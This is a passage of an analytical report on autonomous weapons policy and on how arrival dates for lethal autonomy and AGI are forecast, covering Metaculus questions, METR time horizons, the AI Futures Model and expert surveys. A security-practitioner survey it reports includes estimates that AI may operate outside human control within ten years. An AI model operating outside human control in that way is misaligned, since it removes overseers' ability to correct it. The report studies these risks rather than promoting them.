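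The committee does not oppose autonomous weapons, since it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. But its requirement for a way to intervene could be stricter than the directive. Taken literally, the requirement would rule out a drone like the late-2025 V2U, which nobody can communicate with after launch, however well it chose targets. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a timer or a geographical limit set before launch counts as a way to end an attack. In July the text was still a committee draft, and both chambers would have to agree on it before it could become law.

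### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is building the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026, to get such systems into service. According to Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, it is meant to address an acquisition system that is not keeping pace with technology. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each armed service will also create its own component command.

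Vincent (2026) obtained a one-page memo of 30 November that sets out the command's schedule, and describes it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon is to consult Congress about the command's legal powers by 31 December and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. The command should be able to begin work ("initial operational capability") by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but the officials in charge wrote that the defence secretary could delegate existing powers if legislation did not arrive.

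The October 2027 date applies to a headquarters and does not set a deadline for removing people from targeting. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap "unmanned capabilities" on a large scale, a term that also covers drones flown by human pilots on the ground. The command could still bring autonomy sooner indirectly. If it buys far more drones than the services have pilots, it will add to the pressure to let each pilot supervise more of them.

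### Britain's ASGARD programme

British forces tested Project ASGARD, a digital targeting system, during a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. Human Rights Watch says it is still a prototype. Its promoters presented it as a way to double the army's lethality by cutting the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes.

Based on Human Rights Watch's account, which does not describe it firing a weapon, ASGARD is a decision-support system. But giving people less time to review each target can reduce their role without removing them. If a reviewer used to have two hours for each target and now has four minutes, she must either accept most of the software's proposals or hold up the whole process.

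*Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, criticises Britain's plans over human control and civilian casualties. It also faults the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Even if ASGARD makes strikes more accurate, Britain could not show this without such records.

### The Geneva decision

On 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, but not to negotiate a treaty. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the Group of Governmental Experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting "an international instrument", and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

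The main proposals had been more ambitious. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding protocol, with 25 days of negotiations and a draft in 2027. In October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee on the subject, proposed a compromise of 15 days of negotiations a year for two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The conference kept the two-year period but dropped the commitment to a protocol.

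Any of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing law of war already covers these weapons. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising a Guardian report, attributes the stronger mandate's failure to Russia, while Jurist attributes it to both Russia and the United States. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", but the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed on a clear, immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

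These rules are unlikely to affect any weapon that armies field before 2029. The experts will still be drafting when the American command is due to begin work, and a binding protocol would apply only to states that chose to join it. Until then, the most important political permission will come from national governments.

### The moratorium call and the case against waiting

In its June briefing, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states put safeguards in place. These include reliable data, human control at a pace people can follow, and predictable, explainable systems. The moratorium is aimed at decision-support systems such as Maven, and would presumably cover ASGARD too. The briefing does not cover autonomous weapons, for which the organisation wants a separate treaty.

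The last condition could keep the moratorium in force for a very long time. According to the briefing itself, engineers often cannot explain how a neural network reached a particular answer. A standard based on measured error rates would be easier to meet and check, though it would not show an officer why the machine had picked a particular house.

The military case against waiting is partly about rivals. In the June memorandum, the White House said competitors were already using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". It also argued that AI can make operations more precise and so reduce harm to civilians. If so, a pause would mean more civilian deaths as well as less military advantage. A spokesperson for the American counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues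 new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*).

That argument is convincing for defences against missiles and drones, where a delay of seconds can kill the people on a ship. But American policy already exempts many of these defences from the senior review, and Human Rights Watch's moratorium is not about them. For software that proposes targets, it depends on whether the target might be gone by tomorrow, as a mobile rocket launcher might. The compound in Minab was a fixed target, and checking it again before the war began would not have delayed any strikes.

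## How are arrival dates for these systems estimated?

A forecast about autonomous weapons may give a date for an ability, such as software that can recognise a surrender, or for a decision, such as an army putting a weapon into service. Forecasters get their dates by asking a group of experts once or in several rounds, combining predictions on a website, reading military plans, or extending a measured trend. Each method has its own errors, but some of the widest disagreements arise because forecasters are dating different events.

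### Asking experts once

In a one-off survey, researchers send many specialists the same questions and report the median answer and the spread. The survey measures what respondents believed at the time. Asking hundreds of people makes the result less dependent on any one person's guess, but knowing how to build AI is a different skill from predicting when others will build it. The answers are comparable only if all respondents have the same event in mind.

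Duettmann (2017), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, describes a workshop of 22 people from AI companies, universities and policy groups whose estimates for AGI ranged from 0 to 80 years. An estimate of zero meant either that human civilisation already counted as a superintelligence or that a primitive AGI already existed. The workshop's proposed definition of AGI actually described superintelligence, and some participants warned against confusing the two.

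The participants also discussed why experts might get the date wrong even with a clear definition. People tend to underestimate how long projects take, which makes their dates too early, but judging by examples that come easily to mind might make their dates too late. If one respected researcher's guess spreads through a community, a survey may count it as many independent estimates. Forecasters also get little practice at long-range prediction, because they have to wait 30 years to score a 30-year forecast.

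### The Air Force's Delphi panel

The Delphi method is meant to improve on a single survey by letting experts respond to one another anonymously. A researcher collects their answers, sends them a summary and asks again. The RAND Corporation developed it in the 1950s for the US Air Force, which wanted to forecast how technology would affect war.

*United States Air Force Applications of Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)* (Sigala, 2019), a master's thesis by an Air Force captain, used the method to forecast drone autonomy over the following 20 years. Of the 20 people Sigala contacted, nine agreed to take part and eight finished: three drone pilots, three people who worked on buying and testing drones, and two professors.

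In the first round, the eight participants listed the missions drones flew and those they might fly in 20 years, rated the autonomy of each from 1 to 5, and described the obstacles. In the second, they said whether they agreed with the combined lists, rated the future missions again, and estimated when each of 30 obstacles would go away. Sigala counted agreement by five of the eight as consensus.

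The panel agreed that drones would still fly strike missions in 20 years, and expected the missions to be much more autonomous. Three-quarters of the panellists rated current strike missions at level 1, with a pilot in full control. Their average rating for future missions was 3.6, between shared control and a human who only supervises. One obstacle was "cognitive decision making" by AI, which two panellists expected to be solved within 10 years, four within 20, and two later.

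The panellists disagreed a lot, which the average doesn't show. For attacks on enemy air defences, their ratings ranged from 2 to 5, and three of the eight chose 5, full autonomy. The Harpy had already been attacking air-defence radars by itself for years. But in the instructions for the scale, Sigala described a fully autonomous drone as one that "makes cognitive-like decisions", which a Harpy does not do. Those instructions also cited the Pentagon's directive, under which the Harpy is autonomous, so two panellists could have expected the same drone and rated it differently.

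The study has other weaknesses:

- The first round asked how the Air Force "will/could" use drones, which mixes a prediction with a possibility.
- The timing scale ran from "very likely" within 5 years, through "likely" within 10, to "possible" within 20. Someone who was certain of a solution in year 15 had no suitable answer.
- The panellists never saw one another's autonomy ratings and had no third round in which to revise them. For those ratings, the study was closer to an ordinary survey of eight people than to a full Delphi.

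More rounds would not necessarily have made the forecast more accurate, since people may also converge because they are tired or defer to the majority.

The panel's comments are more useful than its averages because they separate what drones could do from what people would let them do. One panellist declined to rate several combat missions, citing legal requirements for humans to take part in the decision to kill. Another wrote that the rules of engagement would change "when adversaries start doing what we are currently unwilling to do". The two panellists who expected machines to make cognitive decisions within 10 years were both pilots, yet the pilots as a group gave the lowest autonomy ratings. This is weak evidence because there were only three pilots, but it fits the idea that an ability can arrive long before armed forces use it.

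### Military roadmaps

The Pentagon has published a series of roadmaps for unmanned systems, each setting out a "technological vision for the next 25 years". A roadmap describes what an institution wants and intends to pay for, so it is good evidence of which weapons will get funding, but it gives no probability that they will work or that anyone will approve their use. The 25-year horizon also moves with each edition, from 2038 in the 2013 edition to 2042 in the 2017 edition, so an ability that is always 25 years away could appear in every one.

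Sigala took the panel's broad agreement with the roadmaps as limited support for the Delphi method and for the panel's views. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the panel's views were not independent of the roadmaps. The panellists worked in or around the organisation that wrote the roadmaps, and Sigala thought it very likely that they had seen publicity for projects such as the "Loyal Wingman", a drone that escorts crewed fighters.

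### Forecasting websites and the wording of a question

On Metaculus, a forecasting website, people give a probability for each possible date and can revise it at any time. The site combines their forecasts and scores them once the outcome is known. Frequent revision is an advantage over a survey, but few people may answer an obscure question, and a question that stays open until 2050 may give forecasters no feedback for decades.

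A Metaculus question from 2025 asks when a G-20 country will first field lethal AI weapons that are "fully-autonomous", with "no human-in-the-loop". The median estimate from its 17 forecasters was May 2031. They gave a 25 percent chance that it would happen before late April 2029, a 25 percent chance that it would happen after July 2037, and a 7.4 percent chance that it would not happen until after January 2050. By October 2025 the median had moved to April 2031, still with 17 forecasters. That month, forecasters on a related Metaculus question, *Will the United States sign a Treaty* (2021), gave a 5 percent chance that the United States would sign a ban on lethal autonomous weapons before 2031.

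The median of 2031 is puzzling because G-20 countries already have such weapons under some definitions. The American CAPTOR torpedo arguably meets the common definition that SIPRI gives, which would put the arrival date decades in the past. If "AI" has to mean a trained recogniser, the best candidate is Russia's V2U drone, whose versions without a modem appeared in late 2025, more than five years before the median. If "AI" has to mean a general-purpose model that judges situations as an officer would, 2031 might be too early.

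The two descriptions in the headline can conflict. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode with its crew watching has a human on the loop but not in it. But *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), a briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, calls a weapon fully autonomous only if it needs a human for nothing but switching it on, so the supervised Phalanx would not qualify. A question's resolution rules have to settle such points, including whether "field" covers a few trial flights or requires regular service. Someone who reads only the headline and the median can't tell which event the date refers to.

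Suppose that in December 2026 an American drone running YOLO, the free object-detection program, picks out a soldier by itself and kills him, and the Pentagon says nothing. The table shows how the wording of three questions applies to that strike.

| Question | Important condition | Would the strike count? |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, G-20 country | The weapon is "fully-autonomous" and the country has fielded it | Arguably yes |
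| RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone* (2021) | Someone with authority to speak confirms it | No |
| Manifold's *Will we see the first lethal strike by generative AI before 2027?* | The AI is generative, and ordinary image recognition does not count | No |

The RAND question used the Red Cross definition, which a simple weapon can meet, but an administrator later voided the question. The small Manifold market stood at 11 percent in March 2026. That figure is almost no evidence about drones like the V2U, because the market's rules exclude YOLO by name.

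### METR's task-length measure

Extrapolation starts from something people have measured. The best-known measure comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to calculate it:

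1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to estimate the time instead.
2. The AI model attempts each task six times, and METR scores the results, mostly automatically.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

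One way to write the curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model would succeed 80 percent of the time on 4-hour tasks, but 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 10 minutes. A model with a horizon of two working days can therefore be quite unreliable on much shorter tasks. METR publishes 50 and 80 percent horizons but not 99 percent ones, which would require many more tasks, including very short ones. It expects horizons at higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend.

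GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at around a third of tasks of similar length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so the horizon does not mean that a model fails half its attempts at every task of that length. It also does not measure how long a model can work alone.

In the original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR (2026) replaced the task set with a larger one, version 1.1, in January. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and it considered results above 16 hours unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the update of 20 November, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such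 as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Forecasters extrapolate by choosing a target and counting the doublings needed to reach it. Going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year takes 5.6 doublings, or 20 months at the recent pace and 40 at the older one. The forecast therefore depends heavily on which pace the forecaster expects to continue.

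Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. At the recent pace, a factor of 2.3 shifts a date by only about four months. A separate problem is that steady doubling of the time horizon does not always mean steady progress in ability. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

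### The AI Futures Model

Estimating an arrival date from a task length requires deciding what length would be enough. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has built a model to do this. Its first milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model estimates how much computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, this would take. It then simulates how soon companies will reach that level, including the speed-up from AI that helps to build better AI.

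The original version used METR's time horizons to set the requirement. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Earlier that year, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the required 80 percent horizon from three years to one year because a new model had impressed him.

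The August version therefore added two other guides, AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. The forecasters prefer uplift, and their calculation can be simplified as follows. Kokotajlo assumes that engineers now work twice as fast with AI, that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, and that the gain over no AI (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028, counting from August 2026.

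If engineers are only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lower bound, the same calculation gives 2030. The three forecasters also weigh the evidence differently. In August, their median dates for the automated coder were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. All three dates assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) updated their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the latest version, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. The forecasters attributed a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4 percent chance. They kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate and compared them with simpler extrapolations. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher at some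 point in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The forecasters reasonably discarded the simulated futures that turned out wrong, but their new dates now depend on a small minority of the simulations, and they have not established why the others failed. The model's milestones also concern coding, research and office work, and none involve combat.

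### Why coding may be a poor guide to combat

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, but some of the hardest targeting judgements take people only a few seconds. An officer might need a minute to decide that a man with a shovel is clearing a drain. Applied to that judgement, the illustrative curve would give a model with a 40-hour horizon a success rate above 99.9 percent. METR makes no such claim, and warns that horizons probably differ enormously between kinds of work. A model's ability to do a week's work therefore doesn't show that it can make a one-minute targeting judgement.

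Coding also suits AI because software can check the answer. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and works best when the result is quick and certain. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two November tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed tests of AI ability, and METR staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Neither task resembles war, but both are like a proportionality decision in that software cannot check the result.

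Even in software, AI performance on real work may lag behind METR's measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from that measure with data from inside two AI companies. At 80 percent reliability, the projections were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as on Google's. If both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 would delay real work by about 18 months. Naam says the gap is growing, so the delay would be longer. In combat, an enemy also tries to cause mistakes, information may be missing or false, and the task can't be run again.

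However, METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from different starting points, so battlefield judgement might be improving quickly too. To find out, researchers would have to time officers on targeting problems and test each new model on the same problems.

### Why an AGI date is not a weapons date

Even a perfect forecast of what AI can do would not say when an army will use it, because someone also has to permit the weapon and put it into service. Suppose the question is whether some army will, by the end of 2035, field a drone that chooses its own military vehicles to attack in open country. The following chances are invented for illustration:

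- **Capability:** there is a 0.9 chance that the software will be good enough by then.
- **Permission:** if it is good enough, there is a 0.5 chance that the government will allow it in time.
- **Fielding:** if the government allows it, there is a 0.6 chance that the army will have it in service by the deadline.

The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27.

Now suppose that the software could not be good enough without AGI, and that AGI has a 0.5 chance of arriving by the end of 2035. The drone's chance of arriving by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15. The end of 2035 is the median date for AGI, meaning the date by which a forecaster gives it a 50 percent chance of arriving. The drone's median date would be later, if it had one.

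The second and third chances already take the earlier steps as given, so the calculation doesn't require the three steps to be independent. It assumes that AGI would be good enough for the job, and that needing AGI would not change the other two chances. The second assumption is doubtful. If AGI arrived in 2034, the army would have only a year to buy and test the drone, so 0.6 would be too high. Governments might also be more willing to trust such a machine, or more afraid of it.

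With these numbers, making the software certain to be good enough increases the overall probability only from 0.27 to 0.30, while raising the chance of permission from 0.5 to 0.8 would bring it to 0.43. For a weapon that picks out fighters in a town, the chance that the software is good enough might be the lowest of the three. All three steps happened long ago for munitions that seek out radars.

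The sum also leaves out the chance that an army fields a weapon before it is good enough. Suppose that chance is 0.2 whenever the software falls short. This adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to the first forecast, for a total of 0.29, and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 to the second, for a total of 0.25. The gap between them shrinks from 12 percentage points to 4, because an army willing to use a poor weapon does not have to wait for AGI.

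## How have expert forecasts changed, and how accurate were they?

Experts who predicted when autonomous weapons would arrive were mostly about right or guessed too late, and several of them expected such weapons well before human-level AI. Experts on AGI have moved their predicted dates much earlier since 2022, but most of those dates are still in the future, so nobody can yet judge their accuracy. The two kinds of forecast can change independently, because someone can expect AGI in 2047 and also believe that some drones already choose their own targets.

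### Britain's forecasts of 2011

The UK Ministry of Defence made several forecasts in its 2011 paper on unmanned aircraft. The one that other writers repeat comes from a passage about drones releasing weapons without a human. The ministry reported that most estimates for the arrival of AI, "as opposed to complex and clever automated systems", fell between 5 and 15 years away, or from March 2016 to March 2026, with some far later. It was summarising other people's estimates of when a kind of software would arrive, not when a weapon would.

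Whether the estimates were right depends on what "artificial intelligence" means. In that passage, it means whatever a machine would need to handle ambiguous cases of distinction and proportionality. In early 2026, just inside the window, Claude followed 92 percent of the legal constraints in the WARBENCH test's written scenarios. The estimates could generously be counted as correct on that basis, although a drone would have to work from sensor data instead of a written description. Later in the paper, the ministry described "true artificial intelligence" as a machine with at least a human's capacity to think. By that standard the estimates were too early, since the best AI agents still fell short of professional quality on most freelance projects in November 2026.

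The ministry also expected that, until AI arrived, humans would keep intervening at key stages of missions that released weapons, apart from some niche tasks. This prediction may well have held for the reusable aircraft the ministry had in mind. Its definition of an unmanned aircraft left out anything built mainly to deliver a warhead and not to come back. That excludes Russia's V2U drone, which otherwise looks like a counterexample because the late-2025 version had no modem and reportedly used a simple object detector.

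The ministry also forecast progress in recognising objects. It gave a class of warship and a tank in uncluttered surroundings as examples of simple objects, and an individual in a crowd and a particular vehicle in a queue of traffic as difficult ones. It expected machines to manage the difficult ones over "the next 2 epochs". An epoch was a five-year planning period, so this meant by 2020 or 2025, depending on whether the current one counted. The ministry thought civilian photography and augmented reality would drive most of the progress.

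The ministry was right to look to civilian technology, since the V2U reportedly relies on free software and a commercial processor. But the ministry was too optimistic about how reliable recognition would be in war. According to Pentagon figures from 2024, Maven identified only about 60 percent of objects correctly.

The paper also reproduced a chart of autonomy levels from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, with "fully autonomous swarms" at the top. Human Rights Watch read the chart as a British estimate that such swarms could be available in 2025. The ministry had warned that the laboratory defined autonomy differently, so the ministry was not predicting swarms that understood their commander's intent. The closest candidate for a fully autonomous swarm is the group of V2Us that reportedly attacked together in May 2025, though a person may have redirected them.

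### "20 to 30 years", or sooner

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch wrote in *Losing Humanity* that "some" military and robotics experts predicted fully autonomous weapons within 20 to 30 years, or by 2032 to 2042. The accompanying press release (Human Rights Watch, 2012) attributed the estimate to "many experts" and added that some expected such weapons "even sooner". Without the number of experts or the probability each gave, nobody can score the forecast as they would a survey.

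Assessing the forecast also depends on which existing weapons count as fully autonomous. Human Rights Watch defined fully autonomous weapons as ones that could select and engage targets without human intervention, and said none existed yet. The Harpy already fitted that definition. Human Rights Watch classed Phalanx and similar defences as "automatic" because it held that an autonomous robot must operate in open, unstructured surroundings.

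One of its own examples was the SGR-1 sentry gun, which South Korea installed for testing along its border with the North in 2010. The guns could detect people two miles away by day and needed a human command to fire. But an engineering journal had reported that the robot also had an automatic mode "in which it can make the decision". A machine able to shoot people by itself may therefore have existed two years before experts predicted that full autonomy was decades away. The border zone was an easy setting for it, because hardly anyone had a legitimate reason to be there.

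If the forecast was about mobile weapons that find ordinary vehicles in open country, the V2U probably fulfilled it in 2025, 13 years after it was made. In that case, the estimate of 20 to 30 years was too long, and the unnamed experts who said "even sooner" were right. Human Rights Watch also reported that experts thought weapons with human-level intelligence were "much further off", and that many considered them impossible. So far, events have followed the order those experts predicted.

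Military planners made bolder predictions that are harder to check. Human Rights Watch quoted the US Air Force as predicting that by 2030 humans would be "the weakest component in a wide array of systems." Nobody has said how to measure which component is weakest, so people will probably still disagree in 2030 about whether the Air Force was right.

### "Years, not decades"

In July 2015, AI researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons in the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (Future of Life Institute, 2015). The letter said that deploying such weapons would be "practically if not legally" feasible "within years, not decades". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, helped to organise it. Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) reported that more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people had signed the letter by its launch.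 The total later passed 34,000.

The letter identifies the weapons it covers more clearly than most forecasts do. The text that Stop Killer Robots (2015) circulated gives the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet pre-defined criteria. It excludes cruise missiles, as well as remotely piloted drones if humans make all the targeting decisions.

The letter correctly predicted that such weapons would be feasible. Within ten years, Ukrainian firms had small onboard computers that could label infantry, lock on to targets and steer a drone into them. There is no well-documented case of a quadcopter hunting down people who fit a description, but the letter didn't predict that anyone would use such weapons.

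The forecast was vague, though, since "years, not decades" could mean 3 years or 15. The number of signatures is also weaker evidence for the forecast than it seems, because people signed to support a ban and many may never have made their own estimate.

### Crowd forecasts with a deadline

A forecast with a deadline and a probability is easier to score. On the Metaculus question *Assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025?*, 124 forecasters together gave a 38 percent chance, and the middle half of their answers fell between 25 and 64 percent. Metaculus lists the question as closed but gives no result.

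The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. If the answer is "no", the 38 percent forecast scores 0.38² = 0.14, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent. But if forecasters are well calibrated, 62 percent of the events to which they give a 38 percent chance will not happen, so one "no" would be very weak evidence of their skill. It would also be weak evidence about the technology, because a drone could have been capable of assassinating someone even if nobody ordered it to.

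In late 2021, forecasters on the RAND Forecasting Initiative gave a 0 percent chance that the US military would acknowledge within a year that an autonomous drone had killed a person. The site lists no result, and the forecast's accuracy would have depended partly on how candid the Pentagon was.

Another Metaculus question is whether "slaughterbots", a popular name for small drones that hunt people, will kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035. The forecast rose from 68 percent around the end of 2024 to 80 percent on a Metaculus page from October 2025. Over the same period, the estimated chance that the United States would sign a treaty banning autonomous weapons before 2031 fell from 11 to 5 percent. Both changes suggest more use of such weapons, but neither question covers when the technology will be ready.

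### AI researchers' dates for AGI

The longest series of surveys comes from Katja Grace and colleagues, who question researchers with papers at leading AI conferences. They ask when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continues without major disruption. This standard is stricter than matching people, since a machine as good as a surgeon but more expensive would not meet it. Machines could meet it even if nobody put them to work.

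In 2016, the AI researchers surveyed gave a 50 percent chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2061. In the 2022 survey, the date was 2060. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, it was 2047, 13 years earlier. Respondents in 2023 also gave a 10 percent chance that it would happen by 2027.

Grace and colleagues asked some respondents a similar question about occupations instead of tasks. In 2023, these respondents gave a 50 percent chance that, by 2116, machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. That date was 48 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, but 69 years later than the 2023 date for every task. An occupation is arguably just a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The large gap suggests that many respondents had no firm date in mind and that the question's wording strongly influenced their answers.

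None of these 50 percent dates has arrived, but some shorter-term forecasts can already be checked. In 2016, the researchers expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026. Chatbots could do so by about 2023, so the forecast was roughly three years too late. This fits the later shift towards earlier dates, but one skill is weak evidence of how accurate the forecasts were overall.

Forecasts on Metaculus changed even more. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, wrote in 2025 that the site's average estimate for AGI had fallen in four years from 50 years away to five. Metaculus judges AGI by whether a system passes a set list of tests, which might happen well before machines can do every task more cheaply than people. The Metaculus and Grace dates therefore differ partly because they refer to different events.

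### The 2026 survey of security practitioners

The newest survey asked people who work on national security instead of people who build AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports how 111 practitioners answered more than 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute. Of the respondents, 87 percent had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years, and 93 percent had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy.

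The survey used a convenience sample. The researchers sent 350 invitations through their professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for a completed survey. They acknowledge that they probably reached too many people who already considered AI an important issue. All participants were based in the United States. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned against both autonomous weapons and superintelligence, which is a reason to examine the wording of the questions closely, though it does not show that the answers are biased.

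The survey defined AGI as human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and the median best guess for its arrival was 2032. Sixty-three percent of respondents expected AGI by 2032, and 80 percent expected it by 2035. These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities that the group assigned to AGI arriving by those years.

The median date for the step from AGI to ASI was 2038, and the median estimate of the gap between the two was five years. The median dates for AGI and ASI were six years apart, which is possible because the median of individual gaps can differ from the gap between median dates. Another 20 respondents said the step would never happen. If the 2038 median covers only people who named a year, counting those 20 would make the median later.

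Respondents disagreed much more about the dangers of AI than about timelines. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, but the middle half of answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent. About a quarter gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Thirty-nine percent were confident that there would be reliable warning signs before AGI, and the same share were sceptical.

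### Turning three answers into a curve

Each respondent gave three years for AGI: one by which it had a 10 percent chance of arriving, one for 50 percent and one for 90 percent. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use the example of someone who answers 2028, 2032 and 2050. To show the whole group's uncertainty, they combined the answers like this:

1. They gave each person a bell-shaped curve centred on the 50 percent year, with a different width on each side.
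2. A computer picked a respondent at random and drew a year from that person's curve.
3. If the year was before 2026, the computer threw it away and drew again, since AGI could not arrive in the past.
4. It repeated this many times, and the years it drew formed the pooled curve.

On a normal curve, the 10 and 90 percent points lie 1.28 standard deviations from the centre. In the example, the 10 percent point is 4 years before the centre, so the earlier side has a standard deviation of 4 / 1.28, or about 3 years. The 90 percent point is 18 years after the centre, so the later side has a standard deviation of about 14 years. This person thinks AGI might come a little before 2032 or a long time after it, which a symmetrical curve could not represent.

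The calculation works only if each side of the curve holds half of the probability. The researchers call their curve "split-normal", but the two sides of a standard split-normal curve meet at the same height, which gives the wider side more of the probability. With the widths above, that version would give only about an 18 percent chance of AGI before 2032, although the respondent had said 50. The researchers do not say which version they used, so the pooled curve is a rougher guide than the medians, which come directly from people's answers.

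Another weakness is that a curve like this always adds up to 100 percent, so it can't represent the view that AGI may never arrive. The researchers also left out the 10 and 90 percent answers of 17 people, but kept their best guesses, because their years were in an impossible order, such as a 90 percent date earlier than the 50 percent one. Two others had listed their years backwards, and the researchers reversed them. That 17 of 111 experts gave impossible answers suggests that many were not used to thinking in probabilities, which is a reason to be cautious about the exact year.

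### What the practitioners said about lethal autonomy

The same respondents chose from a list of red lines that they would propose for military AI. A majority supported every one:

| Red line | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI may not control nuclear command systems by itself | 89% |
| AI may not start military actions that could escalate a conflict between states | 70% |
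| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous escalation of operations | 65% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

The 56 percent who favoured keeping a human in the loop are a small majority for a group that probably worries about AI more than most officials do. The other 44 percent did not necessarily want machines to kill without permission, since some may have been thinking of missile defences or have preferred rules that depend on the target. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about arms control for AI-enabled weapons, 61 percent were in favour and 10 percent were against.

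In answer to another question, about which kind of AI the country should prioritise, 28 percent of these practitioners chose highly autonomous systems with a narrow purpose, and only 10 percent chose highly autonomous ones with a general purpose. They evidently did not think a system had to be general to act alone, and more of them were comfortable with autonomy in narrow systems.

The published findings include dates for AGI and ASI but none for autonomous weapons. One respondent wrote that better capabilities for national security "can proceed independent of any judgment about likelihood of AGI/ASI".

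### The forecasts and their outcomes

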